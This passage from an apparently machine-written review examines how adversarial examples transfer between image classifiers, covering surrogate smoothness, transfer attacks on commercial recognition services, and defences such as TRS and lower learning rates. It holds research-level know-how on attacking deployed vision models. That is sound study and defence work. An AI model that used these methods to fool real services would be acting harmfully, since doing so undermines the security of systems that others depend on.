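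| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| ImageNette, VGG-16 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| ImageNette, Xception | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Smoothness adds more at the larger budget for every target, though only slightly for the ImageNette DenseNet-121. This method attributes anything the two factors share to similarity, so it may understate what smoothness contributes.

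Individual surrogates follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the input-gradient penalty produced very smooth surrogates, but at 4/255, untargeted attacks made with them succeeded against the DenseNet-121 63.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for standard surrogates. At 8/255, the success rates were 96.9% for the penalised surrogates and 93.0% for the standard ones.

The crossover is clearer in targeted attacks, because their success rates stay further from 100%. Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 targets, surrogates trained with SAM alone reached 38.5% at an attack budget of 4/255, 77.7% at 8/255 and 94.0% at 16/255. Adding the input-gradient penalty changed these rates to 27.1%, 80.0% and 99.0%. The penalty made the surrogates smoother but reduced similarity, and the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness until the budget reached 8/255.

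The untargeted correlations at 16/255 call for some caution because many CIFAR-10 surrogates fool their targets more than 98% of the time at that budget, so their success rates hardly differ. The correlations then depend mostly on the surrogates that transfer badly, such as those trained with strong augmentation.

### What one group's correlations can show

An $R^2$ of 0.9 measures how well the regression fits the surrogates used to build it, so it doesn't show that the regression explains transfer almost completely. These surrogates aren't independent, since many differ only in the strength of one training method or in the random seed, and every surrogate for a given dataset has the same architecture. A stricter test would fit the regression to some training methods and predict the transfer rates of others.

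The training method could also be a common cause of changes in smoothness and transfer. CutMix, for example, changes the labels and the surrogate's confidence, smoothness and gradient directions together. If transfer then falls, its correlation with smoothness can't show which change was responsible.

The surrogate's accuracy and the rate at which examples fooled it were poor predictors of transfer. Their correlations with transfer lay between about $-0.26$ and 0.29, and adding both to the regression usually raised $R^2$ by only a few hundredths. But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept all their surrogates accurate and used strong attacks, so neither quantity could vary much. Accuracy may still matter, since transfer was weak when Wu and colleagues used the much less accurate LeNet as a surrogate.

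### The dispute over commercial services

Mao and colleagues (2022) tested transfer against commercial image-recognition services. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mao's team found no strong correlation between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation. They also found that the surrogate's properties interacted chaotically, and that trial and error was the only way to find a good surrogate.

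Zhang and colleagues replied by sending their ImageNette examples to three services, using code from Mao and colleagues. The table gives untargeted rates at 8/255 and then 16/255.

| Surrogate training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4% / 13.4% | 30.0% / 53.8% | 18.6% / 52.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 9.6% / 24.0% | 38.2% / 60.4% | 35.0% / 82.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 7.8% / 16.0% | 22.2% / 53.4% | 15.6% / 60.0% |
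| Mixup | 8.6% / 10.8% | 20.4% / 39.6% | 12.4% / 33.8% |
| CutMix | 8.0% / 10.8% | 19.4% / 35.0% | 12.4% / 29.2% |
| Label smoothing | 9.6% / 12.0% | 23.4% / 43.0% | 12.2% / 33.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 60.0% | 48.8% / 86.0% |
| SAM | 10.2% / 16.4% | 37.2% / 59.2% | 36.2% / 68.2% |

The Baidu and Alibaba results largely repeat the laboratory pattern. Mild adversarial training and the input-gradient penalty improved transfer, while Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing reduced it. Adversarial training with a budget of 5 did worse than with a budget of 1 in every column, although at 16/255 it was better than standard training on two of the three services.

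The evidence from Amazon is much weaker. The untargeted rates at 8/255 are all between 7.8% and 10.4%. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test on 500 images. With that many images, a rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so most of the differences could be chance. Amazon's targeted rates were also higher than its untargeted rates, at 23.0% compared with 9.4% for standard surrogates at 8/255. This reverses the usual order and suggests that the two rates are based on different definitions of success there.

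The two groups' findings on adversarial training may be easier to reconcile than Zhang and colleagues suggest. On Baidu at 8/255, adversarial training with a budget of 1 raised transfer by 8.2 points, while a budget of 5 lowered it by 7.8. Averaging the two gives an effect of 0.2 points, so a weak overall correlation is compatible with a strong effect that changes direction with the training budget.

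These results don't resolve the disagreement about augmentation, which reduced transfer at both budgets on Baidu and Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues showed that the pattern they found can also appear on commercial models, at least for surrogates from one dataset and architecture. They didn't measure gradient similarity to the commercial models, so the results can't test the proposed explanation.

### Curvature at the adversarial example

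Average smoothness describes the loss surface around ordinary images. More recent work looks at the curvature at the adversarial example, where the attack ends. These experiments keep the surrogate fixed, so its average smoothness over the data is constant and can't explain any difference in transfer.

An adversarial example should transfer better from a broad plateau of high loss than from a narrow peak, because the target's loss surface is similar to the surrogate's but not identical. If the target's peak lies a short distance $\eta$ from the surrogate's, and the loss curves downwards at a rate $\lambda$, the target's loss at the surrogate's peak is about $\tfrac12\lambda\eta^2$ below its maximum. For a distance of 0.2, that drop is 1.0 when $\lambda$ is 50 and 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 5.

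At a smooth local maximum of the loss, no eigenvalue of the input Hessian can be positive. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* concludes from this that lowering the trace near a maximum makes it more negative and the peak sharper, so a flatter peak requires a trace closer to zero.

The paper tested whether adversarial examples transfer better when the attack favours flatter maxima, using an ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this attack had an average success rate of 69.7% over five target models. An earlier method that favours inputs with a high loss and a small gradient reached 64.1%, and a standard attack with no preference for flat regions reached 31.2%. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the averages were 67.8%, 62.9% and 41.3%, respectively.

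These gains are evidence that the shape of the loss at the end of an attack matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the Hessian trace. To save computation, the method uses the curvature along the gradient instead of an average over random directions, so it controls only one of the directions that the trace sums over. It also averages the loss over a region around the adversarial example. Wu and colleagues had already improved transfer by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, without measuring or penalising curvature. The earlier flat-region method also averages over neighbours, so the gap of about five points between the two methods is the more relevant comparison.

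The surrogate's confidence also makes it harder to tell whether flatness itself improves transfer. In the logistic example, the eigenvalue peaks at the decision boundary and falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. An attack that pushes the surrogate further into a wrong answer will therefore often end in a flatter region, even if it isn't designed to reduce curvature. To isolate the effect of flatness, an experiment would have to compare adversarial examples with the same loss on the surrogate but different curvature.

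*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, also from 2025, observes that methods for making adversarial examples had improved transfer without a clear explanation of why. Measuring smoothness at the adversarial example could help explain this, because the average eigenvalue does not cover that part of the loss surface. A surrogate can be smooth around its training images and still have sharp peaks where attacks end.

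## Can training for smoothness reduce transfer between models?

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues train the members of an ensemble to be smooth and to have perpendicular input gradients, to defend it against transferred attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (November 2025), Zimmer and Karame found that less smooth models were harder to fool with such attacks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the smoothness term in *TRS* actually penalises the gradient's length, and the low learning rates that Zimmer and Karame used changed gradient similarity as well as smoothness.

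### The TRS training objective

For each training image and each pair of members $F$ and $G$, TRS adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda_a\,\frac{|\nabla_x L_F\cdot\nabla_x L_G|}{\|\nabla_x L_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_G\|_2} \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty\le r}\left(\|\nabla_x L_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla_x L_G(\hat x)\|_2\right).$$

The first term is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between gradients. An earlier method, GAL, minimises the cosine itself, which is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues use the absolute value because they want the members to differ without contradicting each other.

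Linear models show how much protection perpendicular gradients alone can give. Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary of each of three linear classifiers. If their weight vectors are identical, a step of length 1 is enough to reach all three boundaries. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, the step needs a component of length 1 along each of them, so its length must be $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Perpendicular gradients may give less protection when the losses are curved, because gradients that are perpendicular at the image can become similar a short distance away.

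The second term is meant to prevent this. Yang and colleagues found it difficult to penalise the global smoothness constant $\beta$ directly, so they look for the point near the image where the members' gradients are longest and shorten them there. If a member's gradient is never longer than $M$ in this neighbourhood, the gradient can't change by more than $2M$ between any two points there.

That limits the total change in the gradient but not the Hessian eigenvalue. For example, the loss $0.001\sin(100x)$ has a slope of at most 0.1 but a curvature of up to 10. Small gradients throughout the neighbourhood also make each member more robust on its own, as with local flatness regularisation.

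Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s, which are much smaller than a ResNet-18 despite the higher number. They searched for the longest gradients with six steps of PGD and gradually widened the neighbourhood during training. The search takes a lot of computation because each step differentiates a gradient. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 1,292 seconds, compared with 350 for the strongest earlier method. The full 200 passes would take about three days on the graphics card they used.

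### Results against direct and transfer attacks

The main comparisons were with three earlier ways of making ensemble members differ. ADP diversifies the probabilities that members give to wrong labels, GAL diversifies the members' gradients, and DVERGE trains each member on images altered to mislead another member. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with full access to the ensemble. Budgets are in the L-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

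| Dataset and budget | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.10 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 69.2% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.02 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

TRS was the most robust in every row, but DVERGE did better against the one-step fast gradient sign method on both colour datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 0.02, accuracy under that attack was 63.8% for DVERGE and 44.2% for TRS.

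The MNIST figures also depend on the settings. Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations of the two weights and the neighbourhood's size. Accuracy at a budget of 0.15 ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the table shows the best result. Even the worst was about twice DVERGE's accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, TRS is a weak defence against direct attacks. Of the images the TRS ensemble classified correctly, roughly 17% were still classified correctly under PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). The figure was 76.1% for an ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially, and adding the TRS penalty to adversarial training raised it only to 76.6%. A single ResNet-18 trained with the curvature penalty CURE kept an accuracy of 36.3% at the larger budget of 8/255.

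The results against transfer attacks are better. The attacker made adversarial examples on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models, with 18 attempts per image. The defence failed on an image if any attempt worked. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Ordinary ensemble | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 74.6% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
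| 0.03 | 0.0% | 39.1% | 49.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 45.5% |
| 0.07 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 26.7% |

TRS lost 7.4 points of accuracy on unaltered images and did much better than the others at larger budgets. GAL makes gradients more diverse without smoothing them. At a budget of 0.01, it kept 74.6% accuracy under transfer attacks but only 8.3% under direct ones. *DVERGE* (2020), which introduced the method of that name, reports a similar 9.3% for a three-member GAL ensemble at this budget, and 0.3% at 0.02. Diverse gradients can therefore block adversarial examples made on another model while leaving the ensemble almost defenceless against an attacker who has access to it.

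### What each term contributes

To separate the effects of the two terms, Yang and colleagues trained ensembles with only one of them. They also trained a version that used both terms but shortened the gradients only at the image instead of throughout the neighbourhood. The table gives accuracy under direct PGD attacks.

| Training penalty | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine term only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
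| Gradient-length term only | 80.7% | 13.8% |
| Both, with gradient length only at the image | 30.2% | 0.5% |
| Both (TRS) | 85.1% | 15.1% |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the gradient-length term, and only when that term covers the neighbourhood. The cosine term adds 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on TRS ten times, the standard deviation was 0.07 points on MNIST and 0.29 on CIFAR-10, so randomness in the attack is unlikely to explain these gains. But every repeat used the same trained ensemble, so the repeats don't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

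The gradient-length term also seems to make the loss smoother. With only the cosine term, MNIST accuracy at a budget of 0.10 was 66.2% under a single gradient step and zero under PGD. With both terms, the figures were 95.6% and 93.0%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similarly small gap after adversarial fine-tuning lowered their network's curvature.

The ablation measures only the accuracy of the whole ensemble, so it doesn't show that smoothness reduces transfer between members. An ensemble also becomes more robust when each member gets harder to fool, even if the examples that still fool one member transfer as often as before. When Yang and colleagues attacked each member with examples made on the others, transfer was low for TRS and DVERGE but not for GAL. They attribute GAL's failure to its lack of smoothing. Running the same attacks on the ensemble trained with only the gradient-length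 term would show whether smoothing alone lowers transfer.

### Can smoothing make members more alike?

In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited the spectral norm of every layer in three ResNet-18s, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the output. As they tightened the limit, each network became more robust, but adversarial examples made on one network fooled the others more often.

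Their explanation starts from a bound. If two models' losses each have a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, an input change of length $\varepsilon$ can move each loss by at most $K\varepsilon$. The gap between the two average losses can therefore grow by at most $2K\varepsilon$, so when $K$ is small, the models must respond similarly. But the bound doesn't prove that transfer must rise, since two models that both resist the attack also respond similarly.

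This constant applies to the loss rather than its gradient, but it is close to what TRS penalises, because an upper bound on the gradient's length in a neighbourhood is a local Lipschitz constant of the loss. The finding suggests that the smoothing term in TRS could raise transfer between members if the cosine term didn't keep their gradients from aligning. LOTOS similarly makes corresponding layers of different members respond to different directions. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles under transfer-type attacks on CIFAR-10 by 6 points.

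Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure transfer only among examples that already fool the surrogate, while the theorems of Yang and colleagues concern the probability that an example fools both models. Suppose smoothing reduces the attack's success on the surrogate from 100% to 40%, while the share of successful examples that transfer rises from 50% to 80%. Transfer then rises by the first definition but falls from 50% to 32% by the second.

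### Has anyone tested TRS independently?

The TRS results date from 2021, and earlier defences of this kind have a poor record. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, note that stronger, purpose-built attacks had already broken ADP and GAL. When Yang and colleagues ran PGD on TRS for 1,000 steps instead of 50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 fell only from 50.5% to 50.2%. However, all the attacks they list use gradients, either from the ensemble or from a surrogate, so a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would be a useful addition.

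Dbouk and Shanbhag studied randomised ensembles, which pick one member at random for each input. The usual attack on them runs PGD on the members' average loss, which can miss adversarial examples when the members' gradients are perpendicular. For two of the linear classifiers from the earlier example and an L2 budget of 1.2, the average loss is highest halfway between the two weight vectors, at 0.62. But this moves the input only 0.85 towards each boundary, and neither model misclassifies it. A step straight towards one boundary gives a lower average loss of 0.56 but makes that model misclassify the input, so the ensemble is wrong half the time.

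Their own attack, ARC, avoids this error by targeting the members one after another. They name GAL and TRS as prime examples of training methods that can make a randomised ensemble look more robust than it is. The criticism doesn't directly apply to an ensemble that averages its members' logits, because the halfway direction is then the attacker's best one. But anyone who deploys TRS with random selection shouldn't rely on robustness figures from ordinary PGD. An attack designed for the original TRS ensemble would still be worth running.

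### Lower learning rates make rougher models

Zimmer and Karame kept the same training loss and changed only ordinary settings, mainly the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In plain gradient descent, a step near a minimum multiplies the distance to it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the weight Hessian. The weights can settle there only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with an eigenvalue above 20, while a rate of 0.001 allows eigenvalues up to 2,000. Earlier work links sharp minima in the weights to rough loss surfaces in the input.

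Their measurements agree with this. Over 100 CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rose and gradient similarity fell as the learning rate decreased. The median cosine similarity between the gradients of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and those of the targets was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero for targets trained at low ones.

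They then ran two attacks on the targets, each with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures and looked for flat regions of high loss. Square Attack, limited to 500 queries, sent altered images to the target and used the returned scores. The table shows accuracies for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
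|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate a thousandfold raised accuracy under transfer attacks by 48 percentage points, but lowered it by 13 points under query attacks and by 12 on unaltered images. The paper's headline improvements of "up to 64%" against transfer attacks and "up to 28%" against query attacks are also in percentage points. Both appear in ensembles of three models trained on separate parts of the data, where accuracy under transfer attacks rose from 2% at a learning rate of 0.4 to 66% at 0.001, and accuracy under query attacks rose from 20% at 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1.

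The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but lowered it from 34% to 12% under query attacks and from 69% to 47% on unaltered images.

A defender can sometimes improve robustness to both transfer and query attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size for settings that did well against both. The best single model had accuracies of 51% under transfer attacks, 30% under query attacks and 87% on unaltered images. Both robustness figures are higher than those at the default learning rate. Even without a lower learning rate, splitting the data among seven models gave accuracies of 63% under transfer attacks, 41% under query attacks and 86% on unaltered images. At the same learning rate, seven models that each saw all the data had an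 accuracy of 0% under transfer attacks, so different random starting weights alone didn't protect against them.

### Is it the roughness that protects?

Zimmer and Karame argue that a less smooth target lowers an upper bound on transfer. The target's contribution to the bound they print is

$$\frac{\xi_G}{\ell_G - \varepsilon B_G\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right) - \bar\sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2},$$

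where $\xi_G$ is the target's average loss, $\ell_G$ its smallest loss for a wrong label, $B_G$ a limit on its gradient's length and $\bar S$ the largest gradient similarity. A rougher target has a larger $\bar\sigma_G$. That makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher, which is the reverse of what they claim. The bound can fall only if gradient similarity drops enough to compensate, so it supports dissimilar gradients as the explanation and counts against roughness.

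Their comparison with adversarial training also suggests that a target model doesn't need high curvature to resist transfer attacks. The adversarially trained model kept about 69% accuracy under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks, well above the best tuned single model, and adversarial training usually lowers curvature a great deal.

The learning rate also changes more than smoothness and similarity. The models trained at low rates were less accurate and may have been less confident, which can affect the eigenvalue. Because the surrogates all used default settings, some of the protection may come from a mismatch between surrogate and target. An attacker could remove that mismatch by training surrogates at a low learning rate too.

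The two defences differ in several ways that make their figures hard to compare.

| | TRS | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender trains | Three models together | One model, or an ensemble without a diversity penalty |
| Change in smoothness | All members smoother | Target rougher |
| Gradients that should differ | Those of the members | Those of the target and outside surrogates |
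| Source of transferred examples | Other members, or ordinary ensembles | Ten surrogates with various architectures |
| Attack without a surrogate | PGD with full access | Square Attack with 500 queries |

Like the models trained at low learning rates, a GAL ensemble resists adversarial examples made on other models but does badly when attacked directly. TRS does better than GAL against both kinds of attack, which suggests that smoothing helps once the members' gradients differ. But TRS also makes its members' gradients smaller, so lower curvature may not be the reason it does better.

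A decisive experiment would change the target's smoothness while holding its gradient similarity to the surrogates fixed. One could train one model at a learning rate of 0.001, where accuracy under transfer attacks was 31%, and a second identically except for an added curvature penalty such as CURE's. A loss term on the cosine similarity between each model's gradients and those of a fixed set of surrogates could keep the two models equally dissimilar from the surrogates, and rescaling the logits could match their confidence. If the smoother model resisted transfer at least as well, dissimilar gradients would better explain the learning rate's effect. If its accuracy fell back towards zero, roughness itself would be protecting the target. The attacker should have surrogates trained at both learning rates, and the cosine should be measured along the whole path of the attack, not just at the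 original image.
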